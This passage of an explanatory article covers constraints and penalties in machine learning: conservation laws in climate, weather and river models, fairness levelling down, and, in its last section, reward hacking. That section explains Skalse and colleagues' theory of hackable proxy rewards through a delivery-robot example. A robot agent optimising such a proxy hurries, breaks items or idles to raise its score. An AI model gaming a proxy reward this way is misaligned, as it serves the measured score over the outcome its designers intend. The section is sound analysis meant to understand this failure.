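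The penalties also don't follow a smooth trade-off. Two unconstrained networks with almost the same error have penalties of 91 and 460, and the network at α = 0.01 breaks the laws less than the one at α = 0.25. Without a penalty in the loss, training doesn't directly control how badly a network breaks the laws, so the penalty can differ several-fold because of the training run or the network's settings.

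An earlier paper, *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling* (Beucler, Rasp and colleagues, 2019), suggested that a very small weight could improve the forecasts themselves. With three months of training data, α = 0.01 gave an error of 154, compared with 156 without a penalty, and the advantage was larger in a warmer climate. The benefit disappeared with a full year of data and better-tuned networks. When Beucler and colleagues then searched weights between 0 and 0.02, the best soft-constrained network had an error of 151, compared with 149 for the best unconstrained one.

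### Building the laws into the network

The hard-constrained version predicts only 214 of the 218 outputs freely. Four fixed layers then compute the rest, one law at a time:

1. The shortwave law gives the net solar radiation at the surface.
2. The longwave law gives the net heat radiation at the surface.
3. The water law gives the moistening at the lowest level.
4. The energy law gives the heating at the lowest level.

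The training loss is still the squared error over all 218 outputs, so gradient descent adjusts the free outputs based partly on how they affect the computed ones. The error is 2% higher than the best unconstrained network's. The gap was 8% in the earlier paper, which used less data.

The computed outputs are less accurate than they would otherwise be, because each one absorbs the combined errors of everything else in its equation. When Beucler and colleagues computed the heating and moistening at other levels, the extra error moved to those levels. Doubling the levels' weight in the loss reduced this error with little effect on overall accuracy, but multiplying the weight by 20 raised the overall error from about 160 to 240. The hard constraint therefore removed the need to weigh physics against accuracy, but the designer still faced a milder choice about where the errors should go.

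Designers can build limits into a model as well as equations. For instance, Beucler and colleagues propose a layer that prevents negative amounts of liquid water. If a change would take the amount below zero, the layer replaces it with one that takes the amount exactly to zero.

### Errors that cancel inside a conserved sum

A network can conserve energy perfectly and still put the heat in the wrong place. Beucler and colleagues derive an identity that shows how much room a conservation law leaves for this. Each law requires a weighted sum of inputs and outputs to be zero, and the true values satisfy it. The violation is therefore the same weighted sum applied to the errors alone. If *e*ₖ is the error in output *k* and *C*ₖ is that output's coefficient in the law, then

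violation² = (sum of *C*ₖ*e*ₖ)² = sum of *C*ₖ²*e*ₖ² + sum over *k* ≠ *l* of *C*ₖ*C*ₗ*e*ₖ*e*ₗ

The first part on the right is a squared error, which is never negative. The second part, the cross-term, multiplies pairs of different errors and is negative when errors offset one another. In a hard-constrained network the left side is zero, so the cross-term must equal the negative of the squared error. The identity does not limit how large the two can be.

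Suppose that a column absorbs 100 watts of sunlight per square metre, 60 in its upper half and 40 in its lower half, and that the forecasts get the radiation at the top and bottom right:

| Forecast | Upper | Lower | Violation² | Squared errors | Cross-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90 | 10 | 0 | 1,800 | −1,800 |
| D | 63 | 40 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Forecast C satisfies the physical law, but its squared error is 200 times that of forecast D, which violates the law. The slope of the penalty at C is zero, so increasing the penalty's weight would not correct the forecast.

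The identity also explains which predictions improved in the experiment. The hard-constrained network was the most accurate at predicting the total effect of heating and moistening on a column's energy, which is most of what the energy law constrains. It was not consistently better at predicting the separate parts of that total, or rain, which is hard to predict from the column's state.

### The same networks in a warmer climate

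Beucler and colleagues also tested their networks on an ocean planet 4 degrees warmer than the one in the training data. In the original climate, the soft constraint at α = 0.01 had cut the best unconstrained network's penalty from 91 to 38. In the warmer climate, the two penalties were 250 and 270, so the benefit almost vanished. The built-in laws still held to rounding error, as they must for any input.

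Even so, the hard-constrained network's error rose from 152 to 360, slightly above the unconstrained network's 350. In the deep tropics, where the air was warmer and moister than anything in the training data, networks of all three kinds made very large errors, overestimating the moistening by as much as a factor of five. Changing the inputs helped more. Warm air can hold much more water vapour, so the amount of vapour went outside the training range. Relative humidity, the amount as a fraction of what the air can hold, stays in much the same range in both climates, and networks that used it as an input made considerably smaller errors.

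### Correcting global totals in a weather model

AI weather models predict the state of the whole atmosphere a few hours ahead, then feed the prediction back in to go further. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI Weather Prediction Models Using Global Mass and Energy Conservation Schemes*, added hard corrections to one such model, FuXi, which they ran in six-hour steps on a grid with a spacing of one degree. The corrections act on every forecast step, during training as well as afterwards, in a fixed order:

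1. Set negative amounts of water and rain to zero.
2. Adjust the water in the air so that the total mass of dry air stays the same as at the start.
3. Multiply the rain everywhere by one ratio, so that total rain equals total evaporation minus the increase in the water held by the air.
4. Adjust the temperature everywhere through one common ratio, so that the energy in the atmosphere changes by exactly what enters and leaves it.

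The corrections nearly eliminated the violations. In the unmodified model, the energy imbalance was on the order of 10¹⁶ watts, or about 20 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. In the corrected model it was around 10⁹ watts, which came from rounding in 32-bit arithmetic.

Rain forecasts improved the most. The original FuXi predicted drizzle in places that stayed dry, including the Sahara. Its score for sorting days into dry, light rain and heavy rain was about 20% worse over the first two days than that of the main physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The corrected version scored slightly worse than the ECMWF forecast for the first three days and 5–7% better after that.

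Multiplying all the rain by one number should remove drizzle because, during training, it makes drizzle in dry areas worsen the forecast of heavy rain elsewhere. Suppose that one of ten equal areas gets 18 millimetres of rain and nine stay dry, while the model forecasts 18 for the wet area and 0.2 for each dry one. The forecast total is 19.8. If the water budget allows only 18, the correction multiplies everything by 0.91. The dry areas still get 0.18, but the wet area now gets 16.4, and the sum of squared errors rises from 0.36 to about 3. Drizzle that would have added almost nothing to the training loss now adds much more, so gradient descent pushes the model strongly towards removing it.

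Sha and colleagues explain the improvement this way. The model could have kept its drizzle by forecasting more evaporation to balance it, but evaporation was very similar in the two versions, so the model did not use that loophole. However, the experiment switched on all four corrections together. The first could also have reduced the drizzle, because it counts every negative number as zero, which makes it easier for the network to produce exactly zero. Training a version with only that correction would separate the two explanations.

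Other variables improved too, mostly after day four. By day ten, both versions of FuXi were about 5–8% more accurate than the ECMWF forecast for most of the main variables, with the corrected version ahead. The corrections account for only part of that advantage. Sha and colleagues compare the two versions directly for radiation and heat fluxes, where the corrections improved accuracy by only 0.3–0.5%. They suggest that the corrections stop the forecast from slowly gaining or losing water and energy, which would explain why the benefit grows with time.

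### What the corrections needed to stay stable

The dry-air correction was a problem in the upper atmosphere, where the air holds very little water. The correction multiplies the dry share of the air by a ratio, and because the rest of the air is water, the water content changes too. The unmodified model's dry-air violations were around 10¹⁴ kilograms out of a total of about 5 × 10¹⁸, so a typical ratio differs from 1 by about 0.00002 and shifts the water content by about 0.00002 kilograms per kilogram of air. This shift is negligible near the surface in the tropics, where the water content is about 0.015, but in the stratosphere, where it is about 0.000003, the shift is several times larger than all the water present. Sha and colleagues therefore correct water only in the lower atmosphere, where the pressure is above 600 hectopascals.

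They chose temperature for the energy correction for a similar reason. Early in training, the forecasts are so poor that removing all the energy stored in water vapour might not balance the energy budget, and only the heat in the air is large enough. Training was still occasionally unstable during the first few passes through the data, but starting from a partly trained version of the original model prevented this.

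ERA5 does not conserve mass or energy exactly, and the original FuXi's violations were about as large as those in its training data. The cross-term identity assumes that the true values satisfy the physical law. When the training data violate that law, even a model that reproduces them perfectly has a penalty above zero, so training involves a trade-off between fitting the data and satisfying the law. Here the conservation laws are more reliable than the data, because air does not disappear from the real atmosphere.

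Both versions of FuXi produced forecasts that were too smooth and became smoother with each forecast day. Conserving a global total does not prevent this, because the total is a single number for a grid of about 65,000 cells, and spreading a storm over half an ocean can leave that number unchanged.

### Why squared error rewards blurred forecasts

Suppose a storm will bring a wind of 20 metres per second to one of two towns, with equal probability, and leave the other calm. A forecast that picks the first town has no error half the time. The other half, it is penalised both for missing the wind in one town and for wrongly predicting it in the other, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Its total squared error is then 20² + 20² = 800, so its average is 400. A forecast of 10 metres per second for both towns always has a squared error of 10² + 10² = 200, half the average of the first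 forecast, even though wind of 10 in both towns cannot happen.

In general, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible outcomes. Small features become unpredictable first, so they fade first, and more features fade as the forecast gets longer.

Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025), in *FastNet*, changed the loss to prevent this. Their model, from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, also learns from ERA5 on a grid of about one degree. The new loss splits each weather map into waves of different lengths and compares forecast with truth at each length. Let *A* be the strength of the true waves at one length, *B* the strength of the forecast waves, and *r* their coherence, which is 1 if the waves line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The ordinary squared error at that length is

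(*B* − *A*)² + 2*AB*(1 − *r*)

The second part is the cost of putting waves in the wrong place, and a forecaster can reduce it by making *B* smaller. The adjusted loss replaces *AB* with the larger of *A*² and *B*², so weakening the waves no longer helps. With *A* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, the two losses are:

| Forecast strength *B* | Squared error | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
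| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.56 |

The squared error is lowest when the forecast waves have half their true strength. The adjusted loss is lowest when they have their full strength, and only more accurate wave positions can reduce it further.

Dunstan and colleagues first trained the model on squared error and then fine-tuned it on the adjusted loss. Fine-tuning raised the root mean square error, the usual error score, by a few percent, but the forecasts kept much more of their small-scale detail. The increase was small because the restored detail is in small waves, which carry little of the atmosphere's total variation. For Hurricane Ian in 2022, the fine-tuned model recovered more of the storm's structure at long range and forecast its peak winds more accurately. Both models underestimated the fall in pressure at the storm's centre.

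The new loss still needed weights. Wave strength varies so much between variables that, without rescaling, training would have concentrated on humidity and north–south winds and neglected temperature. Large waves are also far stronger than small ones, so Dunstan and colleagues gave the small ones extra weight.

FastNet produces a spurious pattern at the spacing of its internal mesh, about two degrees, and this pattern grows with time. It adds small-scale variation while blurring removes it, so for some variables, the measure of realism used by Dunstan and colleagues improved as the forecast got longer. When they left out the smallest scales, the measure got worse with time, as it should.

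### Which forecast is better depends on its use

If the main goal is to minimize squared error, the adjusted loss made FastNet slightly worse, and the blurring was not a fault. Some users have roughly this goal. For example, a power company whose costs rise with the square of its temperature forecast error should want the average of the possible outcomes, even if it looks blurred.

Squared error is a poor measure of what people need from storm forecasts. If the two towns issue warnings above 15 metres per second, the blurred forecast of 10 never triggers one, while the sharp forecast warns the right town half the time. A designer who wanted storm warnings but trained on squared error would have specification gaming even without an added penalty. Most weather services want both storm warnings and low squared error. A single forecast has to favour one of these, but a set of sharp forecasts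 can provide both, because it contains possible storms and its average is smooth.

The conflict may also be milder than the first experiment suggests. Dunstan and colleagues report that when they added a term for gradients to the adjusted loss, the squared error stayed very close to the ordinary model's and the small scales were still much more realistic.

The gradient term compares how steeply each quantity changes from place to place in the forecast and in the data. It was meant to remove the spurious mesh pattern, which appeared as a honeycomb in maps of wind derived from pressure. When the term was used on its own, the honeycomb disappeared, even five days ahead, but the overall error rose. The five-day forecast of Storm Ciarán, which hit north-western Europe in November 2023, also placed the storm's centre well to the west of its true position. One storm is not enough to establish that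 the gradient term caused this displacement, but it does show that a forecast can look more physical on a map and be less useful to the people in the storm's path.

In a third change, Dunstan and colleagues scored wind speed and direction separately, with five times the weight on speed. Models usually represent wind by its eastward and northward components, and minimising the squared error in these trains a model to forecast weaker winds whenever it is unsure of the direction. For example, if the true wind is 20 metres per second and the forecast direction is wrong by 60 degrees, the speed that minimises the error is 20 × cos 60°, or 10 metres per second. With separate scores, the forecast speeds moved closer to the true distribution.

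### Penalties that a featureless forecast satisfies

A designer could instead add an equation of motion to a forecaster's loss, as in a physics-informed network. A natural choice is the convection equation from the previous section, which meteorologists call the advection equation, with the wind in place of the constant speed and temperature as the quantity carried along. A constant field satisfies the equation here too. If the temperature is 14 degrees everywhere and at all times, its rate of change and its slope are both zero, so the residual is zero whatever the wind.

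Less extreme blurring also lowers the penalty. If a forecast halves every departure from the average temperature and leaves the wind unchanged, the residual halves and its square falls to a quarter. The penalty therefore favors blurring, as squared error already does. Only the data term counteracts the penalty, and only weakly for features that are hard to predict.

Real weather does not satisfy this equation either. On a still morning the sun may warm the air by 3 degrees in six hours, which gives a residual of half a degree per hour. The true temperatures then have a higher penalty than the constant forecast, as with the smoothness penalty in the opening example. Coarse time steps also add error. In six hours, a wind of 10 metres per second carries a front 216 kilometres, or about two cells on a one-degree grid, so a residual computed from the difference between two steps can be large even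 if the forecast moves the front correctly.

A penalty on missing kinetic energy would count against blurring, which reduces that energy, but a worse forecast can still satisfy the penalty. Kinetic energy grows with the square of the wind speed. In the example of the two towns, the squared speeds add up to 400 in the true weather and only 200 in the blurred forecast. A forecast of 14.1 metres per second for both towns brings the total back to about 400, but its squared error is 234, compared with 200 for the blurred forecast, and the predicted wind is still too weak for either town to issue a warning.

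## Constraints that are met while the result gets worse

A poor weather forecast can satisfy a conservation law because the law fixes only a total. Even a true constraint can also do harm when it conflicts with the measurements a model learns from. Rivers are a well-studied example. Water is conserved, but hydrologists measure the rain over a catchment (the land that drains into a river) with errors, and they seldom have accurate figures for evaporation or groundwater.

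### A river model that cannot create water

The usual neural network for river forecasts is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes weather data day by day and carries a set of numbers forward as its memory. These numbers have no physical units, and the network can predict more water than has fallen.

In the mass-conserving version, the MC-LSTM, each number in the memory is an amount of water. If two stores hold 30 and 50 millimetres and 20 millimetres of rain arrive, the network might add 5 to the first store and 15 to the second, then release 20% of the first and 10% of the second. That releases 7 and 6.5 millimetres and leaves 86.5 in the stores, so the total is still 100. The water released from the first store counts as lost to evaporation or the ground, and the water released from the second is river flow. Training adjusts the percentages but cannot change the total.

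Neural networks predict river flow better than traditional models do. The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that this might be because they don't have to balance a water budget that the data violate. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) used both networks to test his suggestion in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*.

The test covered about 530 American catchments and used two rainfall records, Daymet and NLDAS. Daymet tends to show more rain than NLDAS in the wetter eastern catchments. Frame and colleagues also ran the Sacramento model, a traditional model of soil moisture and runoff that conserves water. With Daymet's rain, it predicted too much flow across the east, so they concluded that Daymet probably overestimates the rain there.

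They report two scores, both equal to 1 for a perfect forecast. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the flow, so a forecast that always gives the average flow scores 0. The Kling–Gupta efficiency combines the correlation with errors in the average and in the variability. These are the medians across catchments:

| Rainfall record | Score | LSTM | MC-LSTM | Sacramento |
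|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | Nash–Sutcliffe | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Daymet | Kling–Gupta | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| NLDAS | Nash–Sutcliffe | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| NLDAS | Kling–Gupta | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The Sacramento model did worse with the biased Daymet rain, while both networks did better. Daymet therefore contains more useful information about river flow despite its bias, and the networks learned to correct that bias, which varies with place and time. The unconstrained network can learn to predict less flow per millimetre of rain. The mass-conserving network can get the same effect by sending the surplus to its loss store, which is probably why its scores are almost as good as the unconstrained network's.

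Frame and colleagues give only weak evidence for their conclusion that conservation laws generally harm predictions of river flow. With Daymet, the unconstrained network had the higher Kling–Gupta score in 323 catchments and the constrained one in 208. With NLDAS, the constrained network scored higher in 282 catchments and the unconstrained one in 249. The mutual information between forecast and flow, which measures how much the forecast reduces uncertainty about the flow, is a better sign of harm. Across all catchments together, it fell from 0.40 without the constraint to 0.37 with it for Daymet, and from 0.39 to 0.37 for NLDAS.

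The result is clearer on Beven's suggestion. With Daymet, the LSTM's median Nash–Sutcliffe score is 0.12 above the Sacramento model's, but only 0.01 above the MC-LSTM's. Mass conservation therefore explains little of the Sacramento model's disadvantage. Frame and colleagues attribute the rest to current hydrological theory. Their comparison cannot fully establish this, because the networks were trained on all the catchments together, while the Sacramento model was fitted to each one separately.

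### The same constraint with less data

Li and Zhao (2024), in *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network*, found a large benefit from the same constraint. They trained a separate network for each of 531 catchments, using Daymet's rain and between 1 and 15 years of data, and tested it on the following 15 years. They also included EXP-HYDRO, a simple traditional model with one store for snow and one for all other water. These are the median Kling–Gupta scores:

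| Years of training data | LSTM | MC-LSTM | EXP-HYDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.457 | 0.530 |
| 3 | 0.493 | 0.580 | 0.605 |
| 6 | 0.606 | 0.633 | 0.626 |
| 9 | 0.649 | 0.660 | 0.624 |
| 15 | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.631 |

With one year of data, the constraint turns a nearly useless network into a fair one, but with 15 years it makes almost no difference. EXP-HYDRO, the most rigid of the three models, is the best with up to three years of data and the worst from nine years onwards. In a second paper, *Robustness of the long short-term memory network in rainfall-runoff prediction* (2024), Li and Zhao report that the constraint significantly improved the score in 55% of catchments with three years of data and in 37% with nine.

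The constraint helps by making the score depend less on the random starting point of training. Each network was trained ten times from different starting points. With one year of data, the standard deviation of the score across the ten runs in the median catchment was 0.146 for the LSTM and 0.044 for the MC-LSTM. With 15 years, the figures were 0.037 and 0.028, so the starting point mattered less for both networks when there was more data.

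The evidence on floods is mixed. When Li and Zhao trained on a catchment's driest years and tested on its wettest, the MC-LSTM had a median score of 0.515, against 0.446 for the LSTM. But Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) reported in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* that the constraint reduced skill in years with larger floods than any in the training data. (The journal has since attached a corrigendum.) A likely reason for the different results is that the 2022 networks learned from 498 catchments at once. As Li and Zhao point out, an event that is rare in one catchment may have occurred in others, so a network trained on many catchments has less need of a physical law.

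### How a wrong constraint can reduce the error

A single number is enough to show why the amount of data matters. Suppose that a river's true flow is 10 units, but a water budget based on faulty rainfall figures puts it at 9. A forecaster also has measurements of the flow, with mean *m*, and chooses the estimate *y* that minimises

(*y* − *m*)² + *w*(*y* − 9)²

The solution is *y* = (*m* + 9*w*)/(1 + *w*), a weighted average of the measurements and the constraint. If *m* is correct on average and has variance *v*, the expected squared error is

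*v*/(1 + *w*)² + *w*²/(1 + *w*)²

The first part is the random error from the measurements, which shrinks as the weight grows. The second is the squared bias from the faulty constraint, which rises from 0 towards 1.

| Weight | Expected error, *v* = 4 | Expected error, *v* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 0.04 | 3.70 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| very large | 1 | 1 |

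The best penalty weight is the variance of the data mean divided by the square of the constraint's own error, which in this example equals *v*. With noisy data (*v* = 4), a weight of 4 cuts the error by four fifths, although the constraint is false. Any positive weight is better than none in this case, because even the constraint alone has a smaller error than the measurements. With precise data (*v* = 0.04), a weight of 1 makes the error more than six times as large, and any weight above about 0.083 is worse than no penalty.

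If one measurement has a variance of 4, the average of 100 independent measurements has a variance of 0.04. The two columns could therefore describe the same river before and after someone collects more data. Li and Zhao's results follow this pattern, although their constraint is built into the network's structure rather than added as a penalty. If the constraint is slightly wrong, a weight tuned on a short record is likely to be too large for a long one.

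The size of the violation doesn't show whether a penalty has helped. At a weight of 4, the average estimate in both columns is 9.2, which differs from the constraint by 0.2, but the penalty has made the error five times smaller in one column and 16 times larger in the other. The formula for the best weight is also hard to use directly, because a forecaster who knew the constraint's error would correct the constraint instead. Comparing weights on measurements kept out of training is more practical.

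### A better score after relaxing the constraint

Strict conservation most obviously makes predictions worse when a model leaves out a source of water. Suppose a catchment gets 600 millimetres of rain a year and another 300 through the ground from a neighbouring valley, while 200 evaporate. The river then carries 700 millimetres. The MC-LSTM has a store for losses but no source other than rain, so it cannot predict 700 year after year, whatever its parameters. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) gives this kind of missing input as the reason mass-conserving networks can be less accurate than unconstrained ones. It also describes a relaxed version with an extra pathway for water from other sources.

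But a gain in accuracy from relaxing the law doesn't prove that the law caused the errors. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025) added a similar pathway to a simple catchment model. The timing and shape of the predicted flow improved more than the overall water balance. Many catchments, especially snowy ones, gained water through the pathway most of the time.

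Snow holds winter precipitation until spring but does not create water. This model did not represent snow explicitly, so the pathway seems to have supplied the water that melting snow should have provided. The relaxed model forecasts better, but the fault was in how the model described storage. A designer who concluded from the score that these catchments have hidden sources of water would be wrong, and might never add the missing snow store.

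### A correct equation with inaccurate data

When the constraint and the data disagree, the designer has to decide which the forecast should match. If a river forecaster will keep using Daymet, it is useful for the model to learn Daymet's bias, because tomorrow's rainfall figures will have the same bias. In other problems, the designer wants the exact solution of a trusted equation, and the data are an imperfect aid to finding it.

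Becerra-Zuniga, Lacasa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data*, studied such a problem with physics-informed neural networks. They used the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow in which the fluid carries its own motion along and viscosity smooths that motion. They chose a solution, then added a source term to the equation so that the solution satisfied it exactly. They could then measure every error against this known solution.

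The training data came from a conventional simulation of the same equation on a coarse, medium or fine grid. Each network had only four of these values to learn from, plus the exact value at one end and 1,000 collocation points for the equation. A fourth network learned from exact values. These are the root mean square errors against the true solution:

| Training data | Grid points in the simulation | Error of the data | Error of the network |
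|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 81 | 0.28 | 0.097 |
| Medium | 641 | 0.0019 | 0.0010 |
| Fine | 7,121 | 0.0000035 | 0.0000053 |
| Exact | – | 0 | 0.0000066 |

With coarse data, training with the equation cut the error to about a third of the simulation's own, but the network was still far less accurate than one trained on fine data. The mismatch between the data and the equation sets a lower bound on the error, which Becerra-Zuniga and colleagues call a consistency barrier. With fine data, the barrier disappears and the network's error is about the same as with exact data, so the remaining error must come from the network and its training.

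The trade-off curves changed in the same way. Becerra-Zuniga and colleagues trained networks with many different weights and plotted the data error against the equation residual. With coarse data, the mean squared data error could not fall much below 0.001, and reaching that required a much larger residual. With fine data, it could fall to about 10⁻¹¹. The curves for the medium, fine and exact data had a sharp corner where both errors were small. This is close to the ideal described earlier, in which a correct equation and correct measurements reduce the trade-off curve to a single point.

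The barrier also depends on the weights, so it is less fixed than its name suggests. In the one-number example, suppose the constraint is correct at 10 and the measurements always give 9. The estimate is then too low by 1/(1 + *w*), which is 0.5 at a weight of 1 and 0.2 at a weight of 4. More measurements with the same fault would not help, but a larger weight on the constraint would. A designer can use this remedy only if the equation is trustworthy and determines the solution without the data. In an inverse problem, the data have to supply an unknown coefficient, so the coarse values cannot be ignored.

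Testing on held-out data can also mislead. If the test values come from the same coarse simulation, a network that reproduces the simulation's errors gets a better score than one that finds the true solution. Becerra-Zuniga and colleagues therefore checked each network against both the simulated values and the exact solution. Most designers have no exact solution to check against, but they can sometimes run a few simulations on a finer grid.

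### Approximate rules for electricity demand

No differential equation governs how much electricity a country uses. Doumèche (2025), in *Physics-informed machine learning*, points out that people still know something about such quantities, for example that demand falls when the price rises, all else being equal. These weak constraints are useful, but a designer cannot assume they hold exactly.

Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting time series with constraints*, treat exact and approximate rules differently. National demand must equal the sum of demand in the north and the south, so they build that rule into the model. Demand in the two regions should respond to temperature similarly but not identically, so they penalise the difference between the two responses. Their models are simple enough for linear algebra to find the exact minimum of the penalised loss, so failed optimisation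 cannot be the cause of a poor forecast.

They also prove that if the true relationship obeys the constraint, adding the constraint never increases a combined measure of the error in the model's predictions and parameters, whatever the noise in the data. The one-number example shows why, since a constraint that gives the correct value of 10 always brings the penalised estimate closer to 10 than the measurements are, by a factor of 1 + *w*.

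The harder test was France in the winter of 2022–2023, when electricity demand fell 10% below its historical trend during the energy crisis. One model adds up the separate effects of temperature, the calendar and recent demand, and keeps those effects constant. It persistently overestimated demand that winter. A second model lets each effect drift over time, penalises the drift, and updates as new data arrive. Outside holiday periods, it cut the typical error from 1.55 to 0.87 gigawatts and the average percentage error from 2.3% to 1.2%.

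The assumption that the past pattern continues was a hard constraint in the first model and a soft one in the second. Part of the gain must come from the newer data, because the first model's training ended before the crisis. But the newer data could help only because the penalty allowed the effects to change.

Doumèche and colleagues chose the penalty weights using data from April and May 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown, when demand had also broken with its usual pattern, instead of data from the months just before the test. This seems sensible because, under the formula for the best weight, doubling the constraint's error cuts the weight to a quarter. Weights tuned in a normal year would probably have held the model too close to the old pattern.

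### Equal results through worse service

A common fairness constraint requires a classifier to be equally accurate for two groups of people. The developer can measure the gap in accuracy exactly and close it completely, but the gap does not show how well the classifier works for either group.

Suppose a screening program looks for a disease in groups A and B, each with 100 sick people. It finds 90 cases in group A and 70 in group B. The training loss is the number of missed cases plus a penalty of twice the gap between the number of cases found in each group. The program could close the gap by ignoring 20 of the cases it now finds in group A, or by lowering the threshold for group B, which would find 20 more cases but cause 100 false alarms.

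| Option | Found in A | Found in B | Missed | Gap | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Worse for A | 70 | 70 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Better for B | 90 | 90 | 20 | 0 | 20 + cost of false alarms |

If each false alarm counts half as much as a missed case, the third option has a total loss of 70, and the option that helps nobody has the lowest loss. Under that option, twenty more sick people in group A go undiagnosed and group B gains nothing, yet training has succeeded in minimising the loss. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that many fairness methods reach equality by making the better-served group, or even every group, worse off.

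The penalty can also help. If a false alarm counts as only 0.3 of a missed case, the third option has the lowest total, at 50. Without the penalty, the original would have had the lowest loss, at 40. The same penalty at the same weight therefore leads to 20 more cases being found at this value for false alarms and 20 fewer at another. The gap is reported as zero either way, so developers need to publish the rate for each group as well.

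Mittelstadt and colleagues propose constraints that set a minimum acceptable rate for every group. In the example, the developer could replace the penalty on the gap with a penalty of 2 for each case by which a group falls short of 90, so that making group A worse off can no longer reduce the penalty. With the higher weight on false alarms, the loss is then 80 for the original, 140 for the option that is worse for A, and 70 for the option that is better for B.

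A defender of equal rates could argue that equality has some value in itself. A public service that works much better for one group may damage trust or suggest that the other group matters less, and people might accept some loss to avoid this. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider such justifications but find that work on fair machine learning seldom includes the measurements needed to support them. In the screening example, the defender would have to identify a benefit that justifies 20 missed diagnoses.

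The objection to levelling down is also weaker when the groups compete for a fixed supply. Suppose a clinic can treat only 160 people and changes its allocation from 90 places for group A and 70 for group B to 80 for each. Group A loses ten places, but group B gains them, and whether that exchange is fair is an ordinary question about distribution.

Minimum rates also have drawbacks. A minimum of 90% permits rates of 90% for one group and 99% for the other, and that gap may still be unacceptable. The minimum may also be unachievable. If nothing the developer can do with the present data raises group B above 70%, the penalty stays at 40 however long training continues. That remaining penalty at least gives the developer a reason to collect better data on group B, whereas a penalty on the gap would have fallen to zero once group A's rate dropped far enough.

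## Reward hacking and the weights of reward terms

In the screening example, lowering the weight of a false alarm from 0.5 to 0.3 times that of a missed case changed which option had the lowest loss. In reinforcement learning, which behaviour gets the highest reward is just as sensitive to the weights of the reward terms, and an agent can choose among far more behaviours than the three options there. The training algorithm may also rescale the rewards, which can cancel the effect of a carefully chosen weight.

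### A definition of a safe proxy

Skalse and colleagues define when a proxy reward is safe to optimise. A policy's return is the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less. A proxy is unhackable if raising its return can never lower the true return. If *T* is the true return and *P* is the proxy return, the proxy is hackable whenever the available policies include two, π and π′, for which

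*P*(π′) > *P*(π) but *T*(π′) < *T*(π)

Suppose a delivery robot's true reward is 1 for each delivery minus 3 for each breakage, but the designer has to guess the weight on breakages. The robot has three policies, and the last three columns show their daily returns under different guesses:

| Policy | Deliveries | Breakages | True return | Weight 1 | Weight 2.5 | Weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
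| Careful | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hurried | 14 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 9 | −2 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of 1, the proxy is hackable because it ranks hurrying above working carefully. With a weight of 8, it still ranks working carefully first, but it is hackable because it ranks staying idle above hurrying, which reverses the true order. The proxy is unhackable at any weight from 2 to 7, so the designer seems to have plenty of room for error.

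That room disappears if the robot can choose its policy at random each morning. If it works carefully on 94% of days and stays idle on the rest, it averages 9.4 deliveries and no breakages. If it works carefully on 60% of days and hurries on the rest, it averages 11.6 deliveries and 0.8 breakages. With a proxy weight of 2.5, switching from the first mixture to the second raises the proxy return from 9.4 to 9.6 but lowers the true return from 9.4 to 9.2.

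### Why different rewards almost always disagree

The same thing happens with almost any two rewards because returns are linear in visit counts. A visit count is the expected number of times a policy takes a certain action in a certain situation, with later times discounted. The return is the sum of each visit count multiplied by its reward. Each policy's visit counts define a point in a space, and all points with the same return lie on a flat surface.

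The robot's outcomes can be plotted on two axes, deliveries and breakages. Along a line of equal true return, 3 extra deliveries offset each extra breakage, while along a line of equal proxy return, 2.5 are enough. Where two such lines cross, one of the wedges between them contains outcomes with a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the crossing point. A change that adds 2.75 deliveries per extra breakage, like the one between the two mixtures, moves into that wedge. Bringing the weights closer together narrows the wedge but doesn't close it.

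Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies whenever the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that around some policy every small change in the action probabilities is allowed. Their proof has three steps:

1. Small changes in the action probabilities produce small changes in the visit counts in every possible direction, so the visit counts near that policy fill a whole region.
2. If the two rewards have different surfaces of equal return there, some policy lies in the wedge between them and the proxy is hackable. An unhackable proxy must therefore have the same surfaces as the true reward.
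3. Because returns are linear, the surfaces then coincide everywhere, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. (Exactly opposite orders would also have the same surfaces, but such a proxy is obviously hackable.)

Because the set of all stochastic policies contains an open set, an unhackable proxy must rank those policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The same is true if we consider only policies that come close to the best return, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because these sets also contain open sets.

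A finite set of policies is different, as the robot's three policies show. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set and any true reward, an unhackable proxy exists that isn't constant and doesn't just copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only the careful and hurried policies, for example, a proxy either keeps the true order, reverses it or ties the two, and a tie makes the proxy constant.

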